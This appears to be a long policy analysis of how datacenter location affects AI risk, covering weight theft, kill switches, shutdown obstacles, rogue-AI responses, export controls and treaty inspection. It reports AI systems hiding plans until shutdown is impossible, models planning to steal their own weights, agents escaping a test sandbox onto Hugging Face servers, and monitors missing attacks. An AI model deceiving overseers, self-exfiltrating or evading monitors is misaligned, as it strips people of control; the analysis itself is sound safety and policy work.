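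This is a good argument about priorities. A company at SL2 would gain more from fixing its passwords than from building a metal room, and RAND's levels put most of the expensive physical measures near the top. The argument is weaker as a guide to how much physical security a company should eventually have. The 12% comes mostly from ordinary organizations and thieves, and it can't include operations that nobody discovered. It also reflects conditions in which remote theft is easy. Once a company limits its outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, a theft that used to take 27 minutes takes half a year, and bribing a technician becomes more attractive.

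AI models that are better at hacking could also make physical access more important to attackers. If models like GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended network for a few hundred dollars, companies will have more reason to disconnect their most dangerous models from outside networks. Attackers who want those models would then have to get somebody or something into the building.

### If the capabilities get out anyway

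A second objection is that physical security protects something that will soon be available elsewhere. Developers publish the weights of many capable models, and RAND agrees that guarding copies of those weights is pointless. A competitor can also distill a model from its answers without access to its weights.

The value of physical security against model theft depends on how far the secret model is ahead of published ones. If published models would match it in six months, a thief gets its capabilities six months early. Those six months could matter a great deal if defenders need them to fix software or prepare vaccines, but hardly at all if defenders don't use them.

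Distillation requires a model's answers, so an outsider can't distill a model that a company uses only internally, the kind of model the SL5 standard is mainly for. A public model can refuse dangerous questions, and the company can block a customer who sends millions of suspicious requests. A thief with the weights could remove the refusals and work in private. Sabotage is just as serious when a similar model can be downloaded or distilled, because a hospital or army that relies on a particular model needs to know that nobody has altered it.

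The objection applies more strongly to ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods that developers use to make better models. Because of better methods, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so a researcher could give one away at a party. The study counts 44 ways these methods can leak, and many involve offices, homes and conferences instead of datacenters.

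Anyone with enough chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build one. Securing a datacenter therefore helps most to keep a finished model away from groups that could never train their own. It does less to slow down a rival state with a large AI industry, which might get the insights it needs by hiring someone who knows them.

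### How a local breach spreads

A thief who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can make any number of further copies. Stolen radioactive material, by contrast, leaves a gap the owner can see, and the thief can't make more of it.

An attacker who steals a model's weights needs little equipment to use them. Eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold a 2-terabyte model, and a standard Nvidia cabinet contains 72 chips. A small group with eleven of these chips could ask the model for help with a weapon. Running millions of copies for hacking or research would require a large datacenter, so a state with many chips could do more damage with the stolen weights than a gang could.

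People who live next to the robbed datacenter are in no more danger from the stolen model than people on another continent. What matters more is how many sites hold the weights, because a thief needs only one. If each site has a 2% chance of a successful theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten sites loses the weights is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The company could reduce this risk by keeping its most dangerous models at fewer sites. Moving all ten sites to the desert would help only if the new ones were harder to steal from.

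A corrupted model can spread even faster than a stolen one, because its owner distributes it. If a saboteur plants a backdoor at the site where a model is being trained, the company will copy the corrupted model to every datacenter that serves customers. The company could withdraw that model from its own machines once it found the backdoor, but it could not withdraw a stolen copy, which would keep running even if the company shut down the site it came from.

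## When cutting the power at a site would stop an AI system

An AI system that had escaped its operators' control would still need machines to run on, just as a stolen model does. This is the best reason to think that location matters for loss of control.

### The argument from hardware

An AI system needs chips and electricity, and both have a physical location. The companies with the most capable systems run them mostly on large campuses that are visible in satellite photos. People can walk up to the machines and turn them off, and a model can't hack or persuade anyone once its power is cut.

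A paper by experts from universities and AI companies, quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, makes a similar case for regulating AI through its hardware. The paper calls AI chips "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning governments can find them, keep them from particular buyers and count them. All three are easier because only a few companies make the chips.

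This argument depends on physical access to the site, not on its distance from people. A breaker works the same way anywhere, but a remote site may be slower to shut down if nobody trustworthy is there at night.

Cutting the grid connection may not stop an AI system unless someone also turns off the site's backup power. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) lists backup systems among the obstacles to building a kill switch. In Northern Virginia in 2024, datacenters ran for hours on batteries and generators. The weights would also remain on the drives after a power cut, so the system would be paused but not deleted.

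### Why the plug might not work

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that AI systems would have a harder time defeating humanity than his imaginary enemies on another planet, because the systems would run on servers on Earth. If people realized what the systems were trying to do, they could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and drastically reduce the number of systems.

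Karnofsky argues that the systems would foresee a shutdown and behave well until they had obtained property that was safe from it, perhaps with the help of human allies. A modest amount of such property might house a very large population of AI systems. Once they had enough weapons there, people might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative. They require a great many systems to share a goal and hide it for a long time.

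In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons to doubt that people would stop an AI by cutting its power. Companies don't like to turn off systems that earn money. A system smarter than its operators would hide its plans until they could no longer stop it. And by the time the operators noticed an escape, the system could already be running on computers elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights in tests, the companies found reasons to dismiss each case.

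The second reason applies mainly to systems far more capable than today's, but the other two could apply sooner. A shutdown is more likely to work if a copy of the system needs a lot of hardware, the operators notice a problem early and are willing to stop the system despite the losses, and no copies exist elsewhere.

### How much hardware a copy needs

The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but some Chinese companies do. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in July 2025, has about one trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has

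8 × 192 = 1,536 gigabytes

of memory, which is enough for the weights and some work in progress. Such a server costs roughly half a million dollars and draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, as much as a dozen average American homes. The New Carlisle campus draws about 74,000 times as much. A model ten times the size of Kimi K2 would still fit in one standard Nvidia cabinet, which draws a little over 100 kilowatts.

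One copy could therefore run in an ordinary office building, where no satellite would notice it. The population that Karnofsky worries about could not. He assumes that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and a current chip manages very roughly 10¹⁵, so 300 million copies would need

300 million × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 30 million chips.

In cabinets of 72, these would draw about 42 gigawatts, more than the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects all American AI datacenters to need by late 2027. Even if better software cut the requirement to a tenth, the copies would need four campuses the size of New Carlisle.

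The argument from hardware is therefore strong for a huge population of AI systems but weak for a few copies. How reassuring this is depends on what a few copies could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so a single server could attempt many such attacks, though it could not do the research of a large laboratory.

### Whether operators notice in time

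In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on July 19, 54 days after its agents first got unintended internet access. OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. The company could have stopped them throughout this period, but the people able to do so didn't know they needed to.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, in which AI systems read other models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the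 alert is a false alarm. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

Taking an hour to cut the power may be too slow if the system has a fast connection, since a 2-terabyte model can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes. Limits on outgoing data that slow down thieves would also give operators more time to cut the power.

Monitors also miss attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

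### Whether they will accept the cost

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because a leading company accepted costly delays after a warning. But OpenAI paused research while continuing to serve its paying customers.

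Turning off a product would be harder. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* warns that businesses could lose whole workflows overnight if a model disappeared. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks a company that isn't liable for the damage may never have a rational reason to use its kill switch, according to USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

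An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a day offline costs a company $100 million, and an alarm has a 1% chance of being the start of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so shutting down is well worth it for society. But if the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss from ignoring the alarm is only $50 million. It would save money by staying online.

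The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, could change this calculation. It would require developers of the largest systems to keep the ability to shut them down and let the government order them to do so. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, less than the cost of going offline in the example. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

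### One site

Suppose a company is training a new model at a single campus. The weights have never left the campus, its outgoing link carries 1 megabit per second, and no customer uses the model. Then a monitor reports that the model is trying to break into the company's other systems.

The staff first disconnect the campus from outside networks and then stop the training job. If the software doesn't respond, they open the breakers and turn off the batteries and generators. The model stops, and the company loses some research time. Developers normally save a training run's progress at regular intervals, so the company could later resume from a saved point or keep the drives locked up. Vermeer says in USA Today that a shutdown on this scale "could be trivially easy".

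Some of the model's effects might continue after the power is cut. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent stops. After disconnecting the model, the staff would need to trace whatever it had sent. But the model could no longer work against them, and the location of the hardware would have been decisive in stopping it.

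### Many sites

A year later, the company has released the model and runs it at ten campuses in four countries. A thief has also copied the weights and runs them on one server elsewhere.

The ten campuses are only slightly harder to stop than the one. The company controls the software at all ten, so it can stop the model with commands from its headquarters and send people to the breakers only where the commands fail. It needs cooperative staff at every site, and the shutdown would interrupt service for millions of customers.

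A company whose model is stolen cannot turn off the thief's server. Police could if they knew where it was, but the server uses no more power than a dozen homes, so its electricity use would be hard to notice. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* similarly says that cutting the power at a developer's own sites does not stop models that the developer has published or that run on other people's hardware.

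Closing the campuses would still be useful because it would give defenders time to look for the remaining copies and repair the weaknesses the model had been exploiting. Suppose it removed 99.9% of the computing power running the model, and whoever controlled the rest could double it every month. Returning to the original level would take about ten months, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The delay would not help if the remaining copies could do catastrophic harm without more computing power.

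### If a hostile system had spread worldwide

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Some participants thought a widely spread system might be nearly impossible to respond to.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It assumes that the AI system is spreading around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer told Vox that people propose such "wild options" without considering whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

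The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines. Vermeer estimates that one weapon would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometers of land would therefore take

150 million × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

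Nobody knows how well electromagnetic pulses would work against an AI system. A metal building without windows reduces the strength of a pulse about tenfold, and large datacenters may be similarly well shielded. The pulses would also wreck the power and communications that people needed to fight back, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable. If the authorities knew where the system was running, he thinks cutting the power to those datacenters or to the region would probably be better.

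Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the system can't spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- Halting the routing system that directs traffic between networks. This would require control of nearly all the largest network providers, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- Turning off the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer finds this more feasible. He doubts that it would hinder a capable AI system much.
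- Physically disconnecting the exchanges and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, some of them still planned, and he considers this infeasible with the internet as it is now.

Any of these measures would greatly harm people, who depend on the internet for hospitals, payments and much else. They would only contain the system, so people would still have to find and remove each copy, without the internet to coordinate the work.

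The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete the system's copies. This second kind might run on whole datacenters, while the rogue system might have only scattered machines. But a tool strong enough to defeat the rogue system might be hard to control. Vermeer thinks these tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative and nobody has built them.

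He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis and working with other countries to plan for one are much more important. This conclusion applies to systems that have already spread. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to datacenters, because they don't have global reach, but he thinks they are probably a critical part of any wider response.

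Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, take a similar view in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They think that even military force may not work once a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. They want the government to prepare dedicated teams and resources in advance.

### Electricity supply as a lever

Large datacenters need permission to connect to the grid, often years in advance, and a government could attach conditions to that permission. It might ask a company to declare whether a site will train or run leading AI models, which work there can stop at short notice, and whether the site's shutdown procedures have passed a test. In an emergency, the grid operator would then know which sites to cut off and which ones also serve hospitals or banks.

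Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, provides a precedent for such conditions. It has a separate category for customers who devote at least 50 kilowatts to blockchain computing, such as cryptocurrency mining. If it discovers within five years of connecting a customer that they misdescribed their use, it can charge them different costs. A similar threshold for AI would cover a full Nvidia cabinet but not a single 14-kilowatt server.

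Cutting grid power is less effective where datacenters generate their own. xAI's campus near Memphis, for example, has dozens of gas turbines. Ireland requires new datacenters to provide generating capacity as a condition of connecting to the grid, which helps the grid but could allow a site to run without it. An effective shutdown rule would therefore have to cover generators and batteries as well as the grid connection.

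Cutting off many sites at once could also harm everyone else on the grid. The loss of about 4 gigawatts of datacenter demand in July 2026 was manageable, but AI datacenters across the United States may soon use several times that. Grid operators would probably need to disconnect them in stages and reduce generation at the same time. Even an hour would be short compared with the 54 days that passed before OpenAI stopped its agents.

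### Switches in chips and software

Other switches would work remotely. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid license. An authority could turn off the chips, wherever they were, by not renewing the license. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to circumvent. The countries with access to these chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. A hacker or a repressive government might misuse such a switch to turn off computers belonging to hospitals or critics.

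Several companies released more limited tools in 2026. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. It can stop one request or every agent in a company. In September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which monitors agents at the hardware level and isolates those that leave their permitted area, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended being ready to cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models, Gulf News reports.

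These tools could stop a misbehaving agent much sooner than a power cut, and without turning off everything else in the building. But they rely on software or chips working as intended, and the agents in OpenAI's tests kept other systems from doing so. A hand-operated breaker is a useful last resort because no software can override it.

### Training spread over distant sites

The single-site case assumes that a developer trains a model in one place. This is usually easier, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Suppose two distant sites train a model with one trillion weights and send each other two bytes per weight after every step. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, each exchange takes

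16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds.

If a step takes 10 seconds, the sites spend most of their time waiting.

Companies can build much faster links, and in 2025 Microsoft connected AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training run. Sites can also exchange results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In the example above, the sites would work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges of 160 seconds, losing about 3% of their time. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method across three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights, a hundredth as many as Kimi K2.

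The effect of cutting the power at one site depends on how the training run is organized across sites. If the sites exchange results after every step, losing one interrupts the whole run, at least until the operator restarts it with the remaining chips. With a method like DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model and the others can keep training, so the power cut would slow the run without stopping it.

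This matters less if one company runs all the sites, because it can stop the job centrally. If several organizations contribute machines, they would all have to agree to stop, or governments would have to reach each of them.

### Datacenters in orbit

Several companies want to put datacenters in space, where solar panels can generate power almost continuously. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as datacenters.

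A datacenter on a satellite would be harder to reach than any on Earth, but a radio signal takes only about 4 milliseconds to travel to a satellite 600 kilometers overhead and back. An AI system on board could send messages and write code for people on the ground as easily as one in Texas. Its physical remoteness would mainly make it harder to switch off for the people who might need to.

Nobody could send a technician or ask a utility to disconnect a datacenter in orbit, because each satellite makes its own power. The operator would normally turn it off by radio, so the command system would have to keep working even if the AI system's computers did not respond to commands. Designers could give the switch between the solar panels and the chips its own radio receiver, with no data connection to the AI system. Many rockets already carry a separate receiver so that safety officers can destroy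 them if they go off course.

Without a switch like that, governments would have only poor alternatives. They could order companies to turn off the ground stations, which would cut the satellites off from most users, but some dishes might still be able to communicate with the satellites directly. The United States, Russia, China and India have each shot down one of their own satellites, but a 1-gigawatt system made of 100-kilowatt satellites would have 10,000 of them, and the debris from shooting them down would endanger everything else in similar orbits. A government could also forbid new launches and let the system shrink as old satellites failed, but this would probably take years.

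## Which country hosts the datacenter

A datacenter on the ground is in some country's territory, so that country's government can send people to it, whereas no police force can reach a datacenter in orbit.

### What the host government can do

The host country's police can enter the building, seize the machines and arrest anyone who obstructs them. Its inspectors can count the chips, its courts can order the operator to hand over records, and its grid operator can disconnect the site. A foreign government has to ask the host to do these things, or put pressure on a person or company it has power over.

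The host country can also set conditions before work starts. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that states could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training begins at a local site. In their 2023 census, only 17 countries had cloud regions with chips well suited to training, so few governments could influence new models this way. Another 13 countries had only older chips, so their governments could at most decide which finished systems ran locally. Norway already requires datacenter operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

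A host country can't use these powers well if it doesn't know what is in the datacenter. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Malaysia had never required operators to disclose these details, and a company that rents out only space, power and cooling may not know who is using the machines. Malaysia now plans a law that would make operators disclose their electricity use and their imports of chips covered by US export controls.

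### Three governments and one building

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two principles of international law that apply to datacenters. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its territory, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its citizens and companies, even when they act abroad.

Suppose an American company owns a datacenter in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, which is training a model there. Malaysia has a claim to jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, the United States because the owner is American, and China because the customer is Chinese.

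If the model started breaking into outside systems, Malaysia could cut the power. The United States could order the owner to switch off the machines, and could punish its executives if they refused. China could order the customer to stop the training or to copy the weights to a server in Shanghai, and the customer might be able to do either over the network.

If the US government ordered the machines shut off and the Malaysian government ordered them kept on, the owner would have to break one country's law. Malaysia would have easier physical access to the datacenter, but that helps more with stopping a system than with keeping it running. Soldiers can cut the power in minutes, while running the model might require passwords that only the owner or the customer has.

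Overlapping claims like these are common. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned datacenter projects outside the United States, and found that American companies operated 18% of them, with 48% of the total investment value. About 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, the US government could claim authority over

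0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%

of the world's total. This is a rough estimate, because the data end in 2024, under-report Chinese projects and name no operator for 36% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a claim isn't the same as control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders.

A government can influence who uses datacenters in another country, as a recent case in Malaysia shows. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a datacenter in the Malaysian state of Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). In November the United States put Speedmatrix, its Singapore-based affiliate Megaspeed and five other companies on a trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry responded by advising datacenters not to host or serve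 any of the seven (The Straits Times, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*).

American officials did not have to enter the building. Malaysia had good reason to cooperate because its datacenter and cloud computing industry is a major source of investment and depends heavily on American chips. The industry made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

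### The risks of building abroad

Brookings published its paper on overseas datacenters in August 2026 to help the US government decide which AI work American companies should do in which countries. The paper begins a nine-month project funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds datacenters around the world. It names four kinds of risk but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work. It is mainly about American security and influence, and only some of the risks could also contribute to a catastrophe.

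| Risk | Effect on national advantage | Possible route to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage | A rival catches up | A thief removes the model's safeguards, or hospitals and armies rely on a corrupted model |
| Foreign law | The host reads company secrets or interrupts work | The host takes over a dangerous model or blocks its shutdown |
| Dependency | The host gains leverage in disputes | The home government is drawn into a war to defend the site |
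| Physical exposure | An attack destroys expensive capacity | The attack sets off a wider war |

Theft and sabotage are the risks most directly tied to catastrophe, though a well-guarded site abroad may be safer from them than a poorly guarded one at home. Dependency on foreign datacenters mostly affects national advantage. Brookings compares it to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and worries that the United States might have to promise to defend foreign sites it couldn't quickly replace. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that physical exposure is a real problem, but losing a datacenter doesn't make any AI system more dangerous.

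Foreign law could increase or reduce the risk. A host government might seize a model and use it for attacks that its developer would never allow, or it might shut down a dangerous system that the developer's own government tolerated. Running the same model in many countries changes the balance, because any one host could misuse its copy, but stopping the model completely would require action by all of the hosts or by the company itself.

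A country's lead in AI may also matter for safety. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. This helps only if the government wants to control it, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

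### When the law follows the customer

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries, and that exports to Southeast Asia rose as demand in China fell. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that overseas datacenters would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

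For years, US export controls didn't seem to cover renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that they didn't apply because the provider ships nothing to the customer. That changed in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS said in a press release (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around the controls.

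Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign datacenter if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo also count. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit is equivalent to

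12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips.

These would draw roughly 1 megawatt, about a thousandth of what the computers at New Carlisle use.

Splitting the work between countries doesn't avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of linked datacenters, meaning sites that share work over a network as one system. A Chinese company that rented 300 H100s in each of three linked sites would exceed the limit.

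The rule can also apply to chips that never move. If a datacenter in Johor switches its existing chips from a Malaysian bank to a large Chinese developer, the change counts as a new transfer and the operator needs a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Datacenters that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. American-run sites are not exempt.

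Location still matters under the law. The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company. BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher in those countries.

Under this rule, the US claims authority over a foreign-owned datacenter because of the American technology in its chips, even if the host and customer are also foreign. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate the rental of computing as a service. A bill to grant that power explicitly hasn't become law.

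The rule does little to prevent misuse by small groups, because running one stolen model takes far fewer chips than the limit allows. It mainly restricts large-scale training and inference by Chinese companies. That would reduce catastrophic risk if those companies were less careful than their American rivals, or if slower competition gave everyone more time. The rule could also push those companies to use Chinese chips in China, which the United States can neither inspect nor cut off.

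### Tracking where chips are

The remote-access rule is about who uses a chip. A separate set of proposals would track where the chip is, mainly to catch smuggling.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a chip could prove its location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Because the signals can't travel faster than light, each millisecond before the reply arrives allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the strait in Johor. If the reply arrives within 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. A smuggler who took the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive in less than 26 milliseconds.

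The weak point is that someone could extract a chip's key and put it in a cheap device in Johor, which would respond in place of the chip while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart think 2024 chips were probably not secure enough against the most capable states, and that better ones would take at least two more years. A possible shortcut is to add a small secure processor to existing chips, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

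Even perfect tracking wouldn't enforce the remote-access rule. A chip could stay in Johor and pass every location check while being used full-time to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The remote-access rule wouldn't stop smuggling either, because it depends on datacenters reporting their customers truthfully, and a smuggler who takes chips to China won't report anything. To control both smuggling and remote access, a government has to know where the chips are and who is using them.

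### Inspecting datacenters under a treaty

Location matters most if governments agree to limit AI development. Each would worry that the others were cheating, so they would need a way to check. In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart imagine an agreement between the United States and China that either country might spend billions of dollars to break in secret.

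One practical proposal needs no new technology. Each country would declare the datacenters that house its AI chips and keep a register of how many chips each one holds. International inspectors would visit and check a random sample. Between visits, cameras and exit controls would make it hard to remove chips unnoticed.

Sampling can be effective. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5% of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 100 are in place is

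0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If only 1% of the chips were missing, a random check of 100 would have a 37% chance of finding none missing, and inspectors would have to check about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. Either way, they need to get inside and choose the chips themselves, which requires permission from the host government because it has authority over the site.

The inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to account for their time. A site with 10,000 chips has

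10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million chip-hours

in a year. If the operator can prove that 80 million went to permitted work, for instance by letting inspectors rerun some of the jobs, 7.6 million remain unexplained. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so a similar run couldn't be hidden at that site. But five such sites working together would have 38 million unexplained hours, which would be enough. Inspectors may therefore have to watch fairly small datacenters too.

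Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with anything outside their group. The company could still use the chips to answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it couldn't efficiently train a large model across groups. The inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the company's code.

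A secret datacenter would defeat all of this. Scher and Thiergart think that intelligence agencies might find sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but that it would be too easy to build smaller sites or hide AI chips among other computers. They prefer to track chips from the factory. When they wrote, fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip before it reached a datacenter.

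Governments have a reason to keep AI datacenters separate from other facilities, because separate datacenters are easier to inspect. In a building full of ordinary servers, inspectors would have more machines to check and more places where AI chips could be hidden. Putting the datacenter on a military base would be worse, because letting foreign inspectors in might reveal unrelated secrets, and keeping them out would look like cheating.

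Putting the chips in fewer places would also help, because there would be fewer sites to guard and fewer governments to persuade. The owners and users could still be anywhere, as they are with cloud computing today. Scher and Thiergart accept that all this would take exceptional political will. Inspection would be much better at detecting a giant training run than a single stolen model running in an office.

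### Blocking a datacenter to reduce AI risk

Some people hope to reduce the danger from AI by stopping datacenters from being built. Moratoriums, or temporary bans on construction, spread quickly in the United States in 2026. By August, most states had at least one city or county trying to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By early November, voters had decided 47 local measures on datacenters and favored tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

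Whole states may also pause new large datacenters. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to do so on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

Most of these measures have little to do with catastrophic risk. New Mexico's debate is about electricity prices and water, and the council in Denton, Texas, cited utility costs, the environment and the grid. But attitudes to AI probably influence the votes. In an exit poll reported in CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a datacenter in their community.

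The local rules are also poorly suited to limiting AI risk. A common measure caps each site at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That is enough to power more than 200 standard Nvidia cabinets. The cap would prevent a datacenter the size of New Carlisle, but a site within the limit could still run hundreds of copies of a dangerous model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made the safety argument for a national moratorium in March 2026, when they introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI datacenters until Congress passed a law to make AI safe. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, presents the delay as a way to let democracy catch up, and Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm" that AI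 poses to society. The bill was unlikely to pass either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

The usual objection to restricting datacenters is that companies will build somewhere else. In November the city council of Aurora, Colorado, paused new datacenters across much of the city but left undeveloped land to the east open to them. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reports that Microsoft applied to build a datacenter hours before the pause began. A resident complained that the "patchwork approach" wasn't working.

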